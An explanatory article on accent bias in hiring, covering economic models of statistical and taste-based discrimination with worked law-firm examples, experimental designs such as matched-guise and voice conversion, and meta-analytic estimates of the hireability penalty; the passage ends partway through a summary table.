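# Accent bias in hiring when evaluators have better evidence of competence

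## Accent in hiring and the question of richer evidence

Accent bias in hiring is the tendency of employers to favour applicants who speak with the accent their society treats as normal over equally qualified applicants who speak with a different one. Researchers have studied it since around 1980, mostly by playing recordings of mock interviews to people who act as the employer. In many of these experiments, the listener has very little information about the applicant besides the voice. Real employers often have more, such as a test score, an hour of conversation, or a year of working alongside the person. Whether the bias persists when employers have this extra information is a separate question, and a harder one to answer.

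Suppose an interviewer asks two applicants for a trainee post at a law firm, "What is the difference between contract and tort?" Both reply, in the same words, that contract deals with obligations people have agreed to take on, while tort deals with wrongs such as negligence, where the law imposes the duty whether or not anyone agreed to it. One applicant speaks in Received Pronunciation (RP), sometimes called BBC English, and the other in Estuary English, an accent of London and the south-east that sits somewhere between RP and working-class London speech. The question comes from Accent Bias in Britain, a research project at Queen Mary University of London and the University of York, whose web page *Attitudes at work* has sample answers to it in several accents.

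Suppose the recruiter knows nothing else about either applicant and rates the RP speaker 7 out of 10 and the Estuary speaker 6. Their words were identical, so the one-point difference came from the voice. Now suppose the recruiter learns that both applicants scored 82 out of 100 on a test of legal reasoning, and rates them again. Does the Estuary speaker catch up or stay a point behind?

### Accents, ratings and signals

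An accent is the pronunciation and intonation that mark where, or in what social group, a person learned to speak. Hideg, Shen and Koval (2024) point out in *Hear, hear! A review of accent discrimination at work* that everyone has one. An applicant described as having "no accent" has the accent that the listener takes for granted.

A standard accent is the one a society treats as its norm. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology gives the example of American-accented English in the United States. In Britain the standard is Received Pronunciation (RP), whose status comes from history and has little to do with its sounds. *Accent Bias in Britain* (Levon, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) describes how London, as the seat of power, has lent prestige to certain accents since the 17th century. RP speakers drop the "r" in "worked", a habit that has long counted as working-class in New York.

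A non-standard accent is any accent that departs from the norm, whether foreign, regional, ethnic or class-based, but studies define the term differently. Hideg and colleagues include both regional accents and non-native ones, in which a speaker carries over sounds from a first language. *Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs* (Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues, 2025) uses "accent" only for people whose first language is not English, so a native speaker from rural Alabama would count as unaccented in its experiment. Results from studies with different definitions may therefore not be directly comparable.

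Hireability is an evaluator's rating of how suitable a candidate is for the job. Accent Bias in Britain asked lawyers and recruiters, "How likely would you be to recommend hiring this candidate?", with answers on a ten-point scale. It also asked them about the quality of the answer, the expertise it showed, the candidate's chances of succeeding as a lawyer, and whether they would like to work with the person. These ratings can differ, since a recruiter may rate the answer fairly and still not want to work with the candidate.

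The accent penalty is how much lower evaluators rate or pay a candidate because of a non-standard accent, with everything else held equal. *The effect of accent on wages and employment* (Melinger, Miranda and Zhu, 2026), a British trial registered in May 2026, measures both ratings and pay. Participants rate from 1 to 10 how likely they are to hire each candidate and set an hourly wage on a slider from £10 to £35.

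Researchers compare a gap in rating points with a gap in pounds by converting each into an effect size, d. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a one-point penalty is d = 0.5. *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) found an average penalty of d = 0.46 in interview studies, so the imaginary recruiter above is fairly typical.

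A signal is any piece of information about a candidate's ability, such as a degree, a test score, an interview answer or a former manager's word. Some signals are much more informative than others. Levon and colleagues played their listeners 20-second clips, which is enough time to form an impression but hardly enough to tell whether someone will make a good lawyer. With a long test that resembles the job, evaluators have to guess much less. Below, "better evidence" means these more informative signals.

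### What an accent leaves out

People often treat an accent as a sign of something else, which an employer may legitimately care about. So it matters what the word "accent" excludes.

Accent, as used here, excludes language proficiency, meaning command of vocabulary, grammar and sentence structure. An employer who turns down a translator for weak grammar is judging proficiency. Taveras and colleagues open their paper with a remark by Alexis Ohanian, the co-founder of Reddit, whose mother spoke good English with a strong accent and found that people treated her as if she were less intelligent. Their experiment separates accent from proficiency by giving every worker nearly the same paragraph to read aloud, a few sentences about coffee or tea, ice cream and the colour yellow. The grammar and vocabulary are the same for everyone but the pronunciation differs, so an employer who marks down a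 reading because of how it sounds is judging accent.

Linguists use "accent" to mean pronunciation, while a dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary, as the University of Sheffield explains. Multicultural London English, which developed among young working-class people of different ethnic backgrounds in East London, is a dialect. Its speakers may pronounce the "th" in "that" as a "d", which is a matter of accent, while a Londoner who says "we was late" is using dialect grammar. Levon and colleagues wrote all their mock answers in formal standard grammar, including those for the Multicultural London English speakers, so that only the pronunciation would differ. This makes the comparison clean but perhaps slightly artificial, since some real candidates would also use the dialect's grammar.

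Accent is also distinct from race and nationality. A Black applicant who grew up in Ohio may have a standard American accent, and a White applicant from Poland may have a strong foreign one. In *Prototypically American*, Nguyen and Wellman (2024) crossed two accents (standard and foreign) with three races (White, Black and Asian) and assigned each of their 375 participants to one of the six resulting kinds of candidate. The distinction also has legal weight in Britain, where the Equality Act 2010 protects race but does not list accent. Levon and colleagues argue that accent can therefore become a proxy for kinds of discrimination that the law forbids.

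### When employers hear a voice

Employers usually start by reading a résumé or CV, perhaps with a form attached, and speak only to the applicants who get through. They can discriminate at this stage, for instance over a foreign-sounding name, but an accent penalty in the strict sense can occur only once they hear the applicant speak.

Employers may also be learning less from written applications than they used to. In CIPD's *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (2026), a survey by the British professional body for human resources, 27% of organisations that had tried to recruit complained of "excessive" use of generative AI in applications. If polished applications become easy to produce, employers have to rely more on the next stage, which tends to be a test or a conversation. The same survey found that online tests and assessments were spreading slowly.

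The first conversation in hiring is often a phone screen, a short call to decide who gets a full interview. The recruiter has the CV and a few minutes of talk, but cannot see the candidate and may not have test results yet, so the voice is most of what the call adds. If the accent penalty depends on having limited evidence of competence, one would expect it to be largest at this stage.

In a recorded, or asynchronous, interview, applicants record answers to set questions on an online platform without a live interviewer, and a person or an AI tool evaluates them later. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied such interviews with real applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Applicants submitted a résumé and a short form with details such as years of experience. Some then recorded audio or video answers, which professional recruiters and a commercial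 AI tool scored. Evaluators of recorded interviews can keep the question the same for every candidate and replay answers, neither of which is easy on the phone. Platforms may also transcribe the speech automatically, so evaluators may read an answer as well as hear it. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) examines how transcription errors affect people's judgements of the speaker.

Software now conducts some interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), an AI voice agent interviewed some applicants and human recruiters interviewed others, but human recruiters made every decision, using both the interview and a standardized test. This is close to the law-firm example in which the scores are available. In *Better Together* (2025), an AI system interviews the candidate and writes a report on the candidate's skills, which the recruiter sees beside the résumé and a résumé score. A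 recruiter who reads the report without listening to the interview does not hear the candidate's accent, though the accent could still affect the report.

At a live interview, in person or by video, the employer usually has more evidence than at any earlier stage, including the CV, notes from the screening call, perhaps test results, and the chance to ask a follow-up question when an answer is unclear. But the interviewer also affects the evidence. Levon and colleagues note that eye gaze, smiles, interruptions and casual remarks can convey bias, often unintentionally, and can undermine a candidate's confidence and performance. If an interviewer keeps interrupting a candidate because of their accent, the candidate may give a worse answer, and someone who later marks that answer down fairly still passes on a penalty for the accent.

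Evaluators have the richest evidence about people they already know. A manager deciding whether to keep an intern, or whom to promote, has heard the candidates speak for months and has also seen their work.

### What could happen to the penalty

Employers know much more about applicants at some stages of hiring than at others, and the question is how the accent penalty changes as they learn more. It could disappear, shrink, stay the same or grow, and each outcome suggests a different cause. The recruiter rated the two law applicants from earlier 7 and 6 before seeing their test results. Both scored 82, and the recruiter then raised the RP speaker's rating to 8.

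If the Estuary speaker also goes up to 8, the penalty has vanished. We would expect this from a recruiter who had nothing against the accent itself but used it to guess at ability, because the test result makes guessing unnecessary. Economists call this kind of guessing statistical discrimination. The vanishing penalty does not show whether the recruiter's belief about the group was true, since a false belief would also stop mattering once the recruiter saw the result. This kind of penalty still harms applicants whom recruiters turn away after the phone screen, before any test.

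Suppose instead that the Estuary speaker's score rises to 7.5, halving the gap. Because no test is perfect, a recruiter who is guessing sensibly will still rely on accent a little, and there is a standard formula for how much. But the remaining half point could equally be dislike that persists after the guesswork is gone. One before-and-after comparison can't distinguish the two explanations. Giving recruiters better and better tests might, since a gap caused by guessing should keep shrinking as the tests improve, while dislike should keep it from shrinking past a certain point.

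At 7, the Estuary speaker is as far behind as before. The obvious explanation is dislike, which economists call taste-based discrimination, meaning treating a group worse even when doing so harms one's own interests. A less hostile possibility is that the recruiter may be worried about something the test didn't measure, such as whether clients will find the applicant easy to follow. Hideg and colleagues describe two main explanations for accent discrimination. One is stereotypes and stigma, and the other is processing fluency, which concerns this effort of listening. A recruiter who ignored the test would also leave the gap unchanged, but the ratings would still be 7 and 6.

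In the strangest case, the Estuary speaker reaches only 6.5 and the gap widens. The recruiter has given two identical scores different amounts of credit, perhaps by taking 82 as proof of ability in one applicant and as luck or coaching in the other. This biased reading of evidence can affect interview answers more than test scores. With a test score, a sceptical recruiter can only decide how far to trust it, but with a spoken answer, the recruiter also has to judge its quality while hearing the accent. A firm's accent penalty could therefore shrink when it adds a written test and grow when it adds a longer interview.

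Some of these changes can also come from how the penalty is measured. If a strong test result pushes both applicants' ratings towards the top of a 10-point scale, the gap between them shrinks even if the recruiter still prefers one. Good evidence also tends to make evaluators agree, which narrows the spread of their ratings and inflates the effect size. If the standard deviation falls from 2 points to 1.5 while the penalty stays at one point, d rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

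## How accent and other evidence combine in an evaluator's judgement

The recruiter in the law-firm example first rated the two applicants 7 and 6, then learned that both had scored 82 on a test of legal reasoning. In the 1970s, economists worked out how far a score like that should move each rating. They had race and sex in mind, but the reasoning also applies to accent, since an employer can often guess someone's group from their voice.

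### From a test score to an estimate of ability

*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) compares employers to a traveller in a strange town deciding whether to eat at the hotel. If the traveller believes the hotel restaurant is probably worse than the alternatives, and checking would take too long, eating elsewhere is a sensible rule, even though the hotel's food will sometimes be better. An employer who knows little about individual applicants and believes one group is less qualified on average is in the same position. Phelps meant the theory for "liberal" employers, who have no objection to working with anyone.

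Suppose the employer can also give applicants a test. Phelps treats each score as the sum of two parts:

score = ability + noise

Noise is anything that moves a score away from a person's true ability, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep, and it averages out to zero. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely something varies. Suppose ability within each group has a variance of 4 on the recruiter's ten-point scale, so applicants are typically about 2 points from their group's average, and noise also has a variance of 4. Because noise is independent of ability, the two variances add, and scores within each group have a variance of 8.

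Now take an applicant who scores 2 points above the group's average. Some of those 2 points are probably ability and some are probably luck. Half of the variance in scores comes from ability, so the best guess is that half of the 2 points does too, which makes the applicant 1 point better than average. (This is exact if ability and noise both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is the usual assumption.) The share that comes from ability is the signal weight, w:

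w = ability variance / (ability variance + noise variance)

A rational estimate starts at the group average and moves a fraction w of the way towards the score. Written as a weighted average, that is:

estimated ability = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, give the formula in this form. They also point out that w is what test designers call reliability, the square of the correlation between scores and true ability.

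Before the test, the recruiter could only go by each group's expected rating, which was 7 for RP speakers and 6 for Estuary speakers. Suppose one speaker from each group scores 82 on the test, which corresponds to 9 on the ten-point scale. With w = 0.5, the RP speaker's new rating is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 7 = 8 and the Estuary speaker's is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5, so the gap halves from 1 to 0.5. With a better test, whose noise variance is only 1, w rises to 4/5 = 0.8, the ratings become 8.6 and 8.4, and the gap falls to 0.2.

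Since both applicants have the same score, it cancels out when we subtract one rating from the other:

gap at equal scores = (1 − w) × believed group difference

Only a very good test reduces the gap to 0.2, because a w of 0.8 requires a correlation of 0.89 between scores and ability. If the correlation were 0.5, w would be 0.25, and three-quarters of the original gap would remain. A penalty that barely shrinks when evaluators see a test score could therefore still come from sensible guessing. Ruling that out requires knowing how informative the test was.

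Several weak tests together can be as informative as one strong test. If the recruiter averages four tests with independent errors, each with a noise variance of 4, the average has a noise variance of 1, and w is again 0.8. This is one reason to expect the penalty to fall as evaluators get to know someone, though a manager's later impressions of an intern are hardly independent of the first.

### When the belief about the group is wrong

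The formula works the same way whether or not the believed difference is real. If the difference is real and the employer has its size right, economists call the result accurate statistical discrimination. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) named the other case, in which the employer uses the group average as a rational employer would but has the wrong average.

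Suppose the two groups of law applicants differ by 1 point, but the recruiter thinks the difference is 2 and so starts from ratings of 7 and 5. After the weaker test the ratings are 8 and 7, a gap of 1.0. After the better test they are 8.6 and 8.2, a gap of 0.4. Both gaps are twice what they would be if the recruiter knew the true difference.

Aigner and Cain didn't think such mistakes could explain much, because employers who misjudge a group will pay some workers too much and others too little, and competitors with better judgement should drive them out. They found mistakes even less plausible than dislike as an explanation, since someone who acts on a dislike at least gets some satisfaction from it. In a footnote, however, they allowed an exception for an error that all employers share. That exception could easily be the normal case for accents, since rival employers in the same country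 have probably grown up with the same stereotypes.

Employers may also get little chance to learn that they are wrong. A recruiter who turns Estuary speakers away after the phone screen never sees how they would have done in the job. Bohren and colleagues call situations like this learning traps. They describe two ways the false belief can arise. People tend to exaggerate whatever distinguishes a group, as when they imagine that most people in Florida are old because Florida has more old people than other states. Or they may lack information. A recruiter could be right about Estuary speakers in general but wrong about the ones who apply to law firms, who may be unusually able.

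Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how easy it is to mistake a false belief for dislike. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each saw 20 short profiles and stated the most they would pay to hire each worker, knowing that they would earn one cent for every question the worker answered correctly. On average, they offered Americans 2.14 cents less than Indians, although the Americans had answered 0.65 more questions correctly, a difference small enough to be chance. If the employers' beliefs had been accurate, the lower offers would have implied prejudice against Americans. But when asked what scores they expected, the employers guessed that Americans would answer 2.72 fewer questions correctly than Indians, which is more than enough to explain the lower offers.

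The employers then learned each group's true average and made offers for ten more workers. The gap in offers between Americans and Indians fell by about half. Some employers may have changed their offers to please the researchers, though Bohren and colleagues think this effect was probably small. A false belief looks like an honest mistake if people drop it when they see the figures, but it may be a cover for dislike if they keep it.

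Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on discrimination published in ten leading economics journals from 1990 to 2018. They found 49 that tested whether discrimination came from dislike or from beliefs, but only 7 that tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

### Why a shrinking gap does not show that beliefs were accurate

When the evidence improves, the effect of a false belief shrinks by the same proportion as the effect of a true one. Between the weaker test and the better one, the accurate recruiter's gap fell from 0.5 to 0.2 and the mistaken recruiter's from 1.0 to 0.4, a 60% drop in both cases.

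Bohren and colleagues prove a stronger result for yes-or-no hiring decisions. For example, suppose two employers both hire anyone whose estimated ability is at least 6.2, and both use a test with a noise variance of 1. The first believes that a group's ability has an average of 4 and a variance of 2. The second believes that the average is lower, at 3.45, but the variance is higher, at 2.5. Both will require a score of at least 7.3 from members of this group. With a second test of the same kind, both will require an average score of at least 6.75. They will make the same decisions after any number of tests, so their decisions can't show which of them is right about the group, if either is.

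To find out whether evaluators' beliefs about groups are accurate, researchers have to ask what they believe and compare the answers with how the groups actually perform, as Taveras and colleagues did for accents. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey by the economist Paula Onuchic, describes a result by Martin and Marx that gives a test for bias without asking about beliefs. If the people an employer rejected from one group are more productive on average than the people it hired from another, that is strong evidence of bias, because this could not happen if the employer had correct beliefs and held everyone to the same standard. The test requires knowing how productive the rejected people are, which researchers rarely know outside an experiment.

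### Dislike

Gary Becker analysed dislike of a group in economic terms in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). In his encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic*, he describes people with a taste for discrimination as willing to give up money to avoid employing, working with or buying from members of a group. The amount they will give up measures the strength of their prejudice.

In the law-firm example, we can represent such a taste as a fixed deduction. Suppose the recruiter believes the two groups are equally able but takes half a point off the Estuary speaker's rating anyway. The gap is then 0.5 with no test, with the weaker test, and with a perfect one. A recruiter who likes both accents but believes in a 1-point group difference also produces a gap of 0.5 with the weaker test, so that test alone can't distinguish the two recruiters. The better test can, because it reduces the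 second recruiter's gap to 0.2. If a recruiter has both the dislike and the belief, the gap is 1.0 with the weaker test, 0.7 with the better one, and 0.5 with a perfect one.

Becker expected prejudice to be weaker where acting on it costs an employer more. A firm that pays all its trainees the same salary loses nothing by turning down an Estuary speaker in favour of an equally good RP speaker. It loses only when the candidate it turns down is the better one. On Becker's account, then, we should expect prejudice to show most clearly in choices between nearly equal candidates.

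An accent gap that remains when evaluators have excellent evidence does not necessarily come from dislike, since the test may not cover everything the recruiter cares about. Bohren and colleagues point out that changing the amount of evidence can isolate preferences only if the extra evidence is of the same kind, such as five customer reviews instead of one. Adding a test score to a degree does not isolate preferences, because the evaluator may trust each of them differently for different groups.

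### Misreading the evidence

So far the recruiter has read every score correctly, which leaves out biased reading of evidence.

The simplest way to model it is to suppose that the evaluator marks down every answer in the non-standard accent by a fixed amount, b, without realising it. Aigner and Cain considered a test on which one group scores lower by a constant amount at the same ability, and dismissed the problem, because an employer who knows about the bias can add the points back. The trouble here is that the listener doesn't know. Bohren and colleagues mention the mirror image in a footnote, an evaluator who wrongly thinks that one group's results are inflated and subtracts something to compensate. The algebra is the same in either case. The evaluator gives the marked-down answer a weight of w, so the gap becomes:

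gap at equal answers = (1 − w) × believed group difference + w × b

With a believed difference of 1 and an error of 0.5, the gap is 0.75 when w is 0.5 and 0.6 when w is 0.8, and it never drops below 0.5. As the evidence goes from worthless to perfect, the gap moves from the size of the believed difference to the size of the error. More evidence therefore leaves the gap unchanged if the error equals the believed difference, and widens it if the error is larger. The recruiter in the earlier example, who raised the RP speaker to 8 and the Estuary speaker only to 6.5, would fit the last case with an error of 2 points.

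Biased reading and dislike can both leave a permanent gap, but only the gap from biased reading depends on the kind of evidence. An evaluator who dislikes an accent takes off the same half point after reading a written test as after hearing an interview, while one who only mishears answers makes no such error on a written test. Suppose the second evaluator has a believed difference of 1 and an error of 1, and conducts an interview with a noise variance of 4. The gap is 1.0, the same as before the interview. If the evaluator then adds a written test with a noise variance of 1, the test gets two-thirds of the weight, the interview and the group average get one-sixth each, and the gap falls to 0.33. Adding three more interviews instead would leave the gap at 1.0.

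### When accented speech is harder to judge

Listeners may also get less information from accented speech without being biased against the accent. They may miss words, or spend so much effort following each sentence that they lose the argument. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, mention language barriers as one reason employers might read some groups' signals less accurately than others'. Taveras and colleagues cite research in which accents slowed comprehension, and research in which the delay shrank as listeners adapted.

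In the formula, this means more noise for one group. Suppose RP and foreign-accented applicants are equally able, both with an average of 7, and the recruiter knows it. Interview answers have a noise variance of 1 for RP speakers and 4 for foreign-accented speakers, which gives the answers weights of 0.8 and 0.5. For an answer worth 9, the recruiter's estimate is 8.6 for an RP speaker and 8.0 for a foreign-accented one. For an answer worth 5, the estimates are 5.4 and 6.0. A recruiter who can't hear an answer clearly relies more on the average, and so underrates strong candidates with foreign accents and overrates weak ones.

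These errors cancel out across all applicants, but employers hire only some of them. If a firm accepts only people with an estimate of 8.5 or more, it accepts about 20% of the RP speakers and about 14% of the accented ones. Fang and Moro describe a model by Cornell and Welch (1996) in which, as the number of candidates per job grows, it becomes almost certain that every job goes to the group with the clearer signals. For jobs where employers reject only the few worst applicants, unclear signals would be an advantage.

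Aigner and Cain described another way unclear signals can hurt a group. The recruiter is still less sure about the accented candidates after the interview, and a cautious employer will pay less for someone whose ability is uncertain. But they doubted that caution could explain large pay gaps, because a big firm can absorb a few bad hires and less cautious employers would compete for the people whom cautious ones undervalue.

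Moving from a very short interview to a decent one can widen the gap for strong accented candidates before better evidence starts to narrow it. Suppose a candidate is 2 points above average, and their answers always carry four times as much noise as those of an equally strong RP speaker. If the interview is so short that the noise variances are 16 for the RP speaker and 64 for the accented candidate, the gap is about 0.28, because the recruiter hardly relies on either candidate's answers. The gap grows to 0.6 when the variances are 1 and 4, and falls back to 0.28 when they are 0.25 and 1.

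Distrusting a score reduces its weight, just as noise does. If the recruiter attributes the Estuary speaker's 82 mostly to luck and gives it a weight of only one-sixth, the rating is 6.5, the same as with the 2-point misreading. Poor scores distinguish distrust from misreading. If both applicants had scored the equivalent of 3, the recruiter who subtracts 2 points would rate the Estuary speaker 1.5 points below the other applicant, while the recruiter who distrusts the score would rate the Estuary speaker half a point above.

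### Equal scores and average gaps

Each gap above is between two people with the same score or the same answer, which is what an experiment measures when it plays identical words in two accents. A firm's hiring records instead show the gap between the average ratings of all its RP applicants and all its Estuary applicants.

If the groups really differ by 1 point and the recruiter knows it, the gap between the group averages is 1 point however good the test is. Better evidence narrows the gap between people with equal scores, but it also reveals more of the real difference between the groups. The average gap is w times the true difference plus (1 − w) times the believed one, where w is the weight the recruiter gives the test. If the recruiter believes the difference is 2 points when it is really 1, the average gap falls from 1.5 with the weaker test to 1.2 with the better one, and approaches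 1 as the test improves further. Where dislike and misreading play no part, an average gap that changes as tests improve is therefore a sign of false beliefs. The gap at equal scores can't provide that sign, because it shrinks whether the recruiter's beliefs are true or false.

Economists have disagreed about which of the two gaps counts as discrimination. Phelps compares people with equal signals, as do Bohren and colleagues. Aigner and Cain argue that there is no economic discrimination when each group's average pay matches its average productivity, even if an Estuary speaker earns less than an RP speaker with the same score.

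*Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) studies average pay when groups are equally skilled but employers think otherwise. Better information moves each group's average pay away from what employers' beliefs implied and towards what the group's actual skill warrants. This always narrows the pay gap in the simple model used here, but it may not when employers also decide who does which job.

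In one of their examples, half of each group is strong, but employers believe that three-quarters of one group is strong and only a quarter of the other. A strong worker produces 1 in a routine job and 4 in a risky one, while a weak worker produces nothing in the routine job and loses 4 in the risky one. With no evidence, employers put the favoured group in the risky job and the other in the routine job, and the gap in average pay is 1.75. A test that identifies workers correctly 69% of the time cuts the gap to about 1.49. If the test is more accurate than that, employers begin to move favoured workers with bad results out of the risky job, which raises that group's average pay. Workers in the other group can't yet get the risky job even with a good result. When the test is right 80% of the time, the gap has risen to about 1.58. It then falls as the test improves, and reaches zero with a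 perfect test.

### What each cause predicts

The table below leaves out job assignment and shows the gap at equal scores, in points on the ten-point scale. A negative gap means the candidate with the non-standard accent is ahead. In the last two rows, w is the weight for the candidate with the standard accent, and the answers of the candidate with the non-standard accent have four times as much noise.

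| Cause | Assumptions | Weaker evidence (w = 0.5) | Better evidence (w = 0.8) | Perfect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate statistical discrimination | Believed and true difference of 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Inaccurate statistical discrimination | Believed difference of 2, true difference of 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Taste-based discrimination | Fixed deduction of 0.5, no believed difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
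| Biased reading, small error | Error of 0.5, believed difference of 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Biased reading, large error | Error of 1.5, believed difference of 1 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Noisier signal, strong candidate | Score 2 points above average, no believed difference | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Noisier signal, weak candidate | Score 2 points below average, no believed difference | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

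## How experiments isolate accent, and the average penalty they find

The gaps in the law-firm example depend on the two applicants differing only in accent. In real interviews, people with different accents also differ in what they say, how fast they speak and how pleasant they are to listen to. To measure the accent penalty, researchers have to remove those other differences, and no method removes all of them.

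### One speaker in two accents

In the 1960s, Wallace Lambert's group at McGill University in Montreal wanted to know what French Canadians really thought of English and French. They recorded bilingual speakers in both languages and let listeners believe that every recording came from a different person. Because the same person spoke both versions, a difference in the ratings had to come from the language. Researchers call the two versions guises and the method a matched-guise design. In a hiring experiment, a speaker who can use two accents records the same interview answer in each, and listeners rate the recordings believing they come from two candidates.

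Recording the same speaker in two accents keeps age, sex and natural voice the same, but the performance can still differ. Someone who grew up with an Estuary accent and learned RP at drama school may sound relaxed in one recording and slower and more careful in the other. Listeners would then be reacting partly to manner and pace. If the speaker exaggerates the accent, the measured penalty may be larger than the one real applicants face. The experiment also tests only one person's version of the accent, however many people listen.

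### Several speakers with one script

Another way to isolate accent is to have people who really have the accents read the same words. *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* (Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich, 2026) used eight men, four native speakers of English and four of Spanish. Half of each group sounded gay, because the researchers were also studying bias about sexual orientation. Each man recorded four scripted answers to the question "What makes you a good candidate for this job?", one for each of four jobs ranging from bus driver to school principal. Each of the 192 listeners, all residents of Calgary, heard four of the 32 recordings and rated how likely they would be to hire each speaker on a scale from 1 to 100.

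The native Spanish speakers scored 7.3 points lower on average, with a standard error of 2.5 points. With only four voices in each group, the true penalty could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to about 13. Recruiting thousands more listeners would hardly narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of voices. If one of the Spanish speakers happened to have a dull voice, adding listeners would not average that out.

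Using more speakers would average out individual quirks, but not differences that go along with the accent. If people speak more slowly in a second language, almost every foreign-accented recording will be slower, and the measured effect of accent will include the effect of pace.

People reading aloud also sound different from applicants answering a question. *Assessing language-based discrimination in Australia* avoided this by taking its clips from interviews that linguists had recorded for other purposes, with speakers from Anglo, Cantonese, Lebanese and other backgrounds. The speech is natural, but the speakers say different things, some of which may be more impressive than others.

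Researchers can separate the effect of hearing a speaker from the effect of the words by giving a second group of evaluators transcripts of the same answers. For example, if readers rate one group of speakers 0.3 points lower than another, and listeners rate them 1 point lower, hearing the speakers accounts for the other 0.7 points.

Even when everyone reads the same script, a transcript can show whether a gap between accents is a penalty for one or a bonus for the other. Suppose listeners give the RP version of the contract-and-tort answer 7 and the Estuary version 6. If readers give the transcript 6, the RP speaker gained a point from being heard and the Estuary speaker lost nothing. But a transcript removes pace, hesitation and warmth along with the accent, so it can't show which of these caused the difference.

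### Changing the voice with software

Voice conversion software is meant to separate a recording's pronunciation from the qualities that identify the speaker, then rebuild the speech with one of the two replaced. An experimenter can give every speaker the same voice while keeping their own pronunciation, so that listeners can't favour a richer or younger voice. The experimenter can also keep the voice and replace the accent, as in a matched-guise study, but without needing a speaker who can perform both accents.

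*Voice-preserving Zero-shot Multiple Accent Conversion* (2022) describes a system of the second kind. Most listeners thought its converted recordings sounded almost as much like the original speaker as that person's other genuine recordings did. Listeners also tended to say the converted version sounded more American than the original.

Separating accent from voice is hard, though, and the accent can be lost in the process. In *Accent and Speaker Disentanglement in Many-to-many Voice Conversion* (2020), a baseline system meant to produce the accent of Tianjin, a city near Beijing, produced something closer to standard Mandarin. Improved versions reproduced the accent much better. Listeners rated the sound quality of one of them 3.90 out of 5 in standard Mandarin and 3.67 in the Tianjin accent. That difference is within the margin of error, but a real difference would matter because the video-interview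 experiments below found that poor sound alone can lower hireability ratings.

Researchers can also generate the speech from text, either with a stock computer voice or with a clone of a real person's voice. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, used three systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers with heavy regional accents and 20 speakers of standard Mandarin, then played the originals and the clones to 67 listeners. The clones were easier to understand than the originals, especially for the accented speakers. The accented speakers' clones also sounded less like them than the standard speakers' clones sounded like theirs. Yang and colleagues think the systems may weaken the accent. If so, an experiment using these clones would probably understate the accent penalty.

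A researcher who checked the clones only with software might miss the problem. Yang and colleagues also compared originals and clones using five speaker-recognition models. After adjusting for variation among each person's own recordings, they found no difference between accented and standard speakers, although human listeners did notice one.

Synthetic speech can also exaggerate the penalty if it sounds more artificial in some accents than in others. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), listeners rated how natural speech sounded in various English accents. Sharing the speaker's accent made no clear difference to ratings of real recordings, but when the researchers added synthetic samples, listeners rated speech in their own accent as more natural. Most of the listeners were in the United States, and the researchers suspect that the speech models, trained mainly on American English, produced better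 American speech.

In *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment* (Barnstone, 2025), people heard a job applicant's statement in either a human or a computer voice. They rated the applicant's hireability 74 out of 100 in the human voice and 59 in the computer voice (d = 0.66), a larger gap than the average accent penalty. An experiment that compared a human RP speaker with a synthetic Estuary speaker would therefore mostly measure the effect of the computer voice.

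### What listeners infer about the speaker

Even with a perfect recording, listeners may guess the speaker's ethnicity from the accent. Someone who hears a Mandarin accent will probably picture a Chinese speaker, and a low rating may reflect an attitude to Chinese people. The experiment still measures the effect of the accent correctly, since the accent prompted the guess. But it can't show whether the listener objected to the pronunciation or to the ethnicity.

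People can also judge a speaker's accent by the speaker's apparent ethnicity. The Psychonomic Society's *You heard that right* describes experiments in which Yi Zheng and Arthur Samuel varied apparent ethnicity, partly with video. It affected how strong an accent people reported, but not what they perceived. Ratings of accent strength in video interviews may therefore partly reflect how the speaker looks.

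Nguyen and Wellman's experiment crossed accent with race to separate their effects. According to Hideg and colleagues, White and Black candidates with foreign accents received lower hiring recommendations because listeners saw them as less American. That explanation did not hold for Asian candidates, perhaps because some listeners think of Asian Americans as foreign regardless of accent.

### The average penalty

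A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to larger ones. *A meta-analysis of the effects of speakers' accents on interpersonal evaluations* (Fuertes, Gottdiener and colleagues, 2012) was an early one on accents, combining 116 effect sizes from 20 studies. It sorted the ratings into status (such as intelligence and social class), solidarity (such as trustworthiness) and dynamism (how lively a speaker seems). It found that accents had powerful effects on how listeners judged speakers, especially when the comparison was with the accent of American network broadcasters. But these were general judgements of people, and a listener may find someone less refined and still be willing to hire them.

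Three teams have since pooled studies of hiring. Spence, Hornsey and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?*, used studies from six countries, mostly of English and German. Maindidze and colleagues focused on interviews. The third team, led by Niklas Schulte, included speakers of regional dialects and ethnic varieties of English and German (Freie Universität Berlin, *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants*, 2024). Its average may therefore reflect some differences in grammar and vocabulary as well as accent.

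| Meta-analysis | Studies or effect sizes | Evaluators | Average hireability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues | 139 effect sizes from 27 studies | 4,576 | 0.47 |
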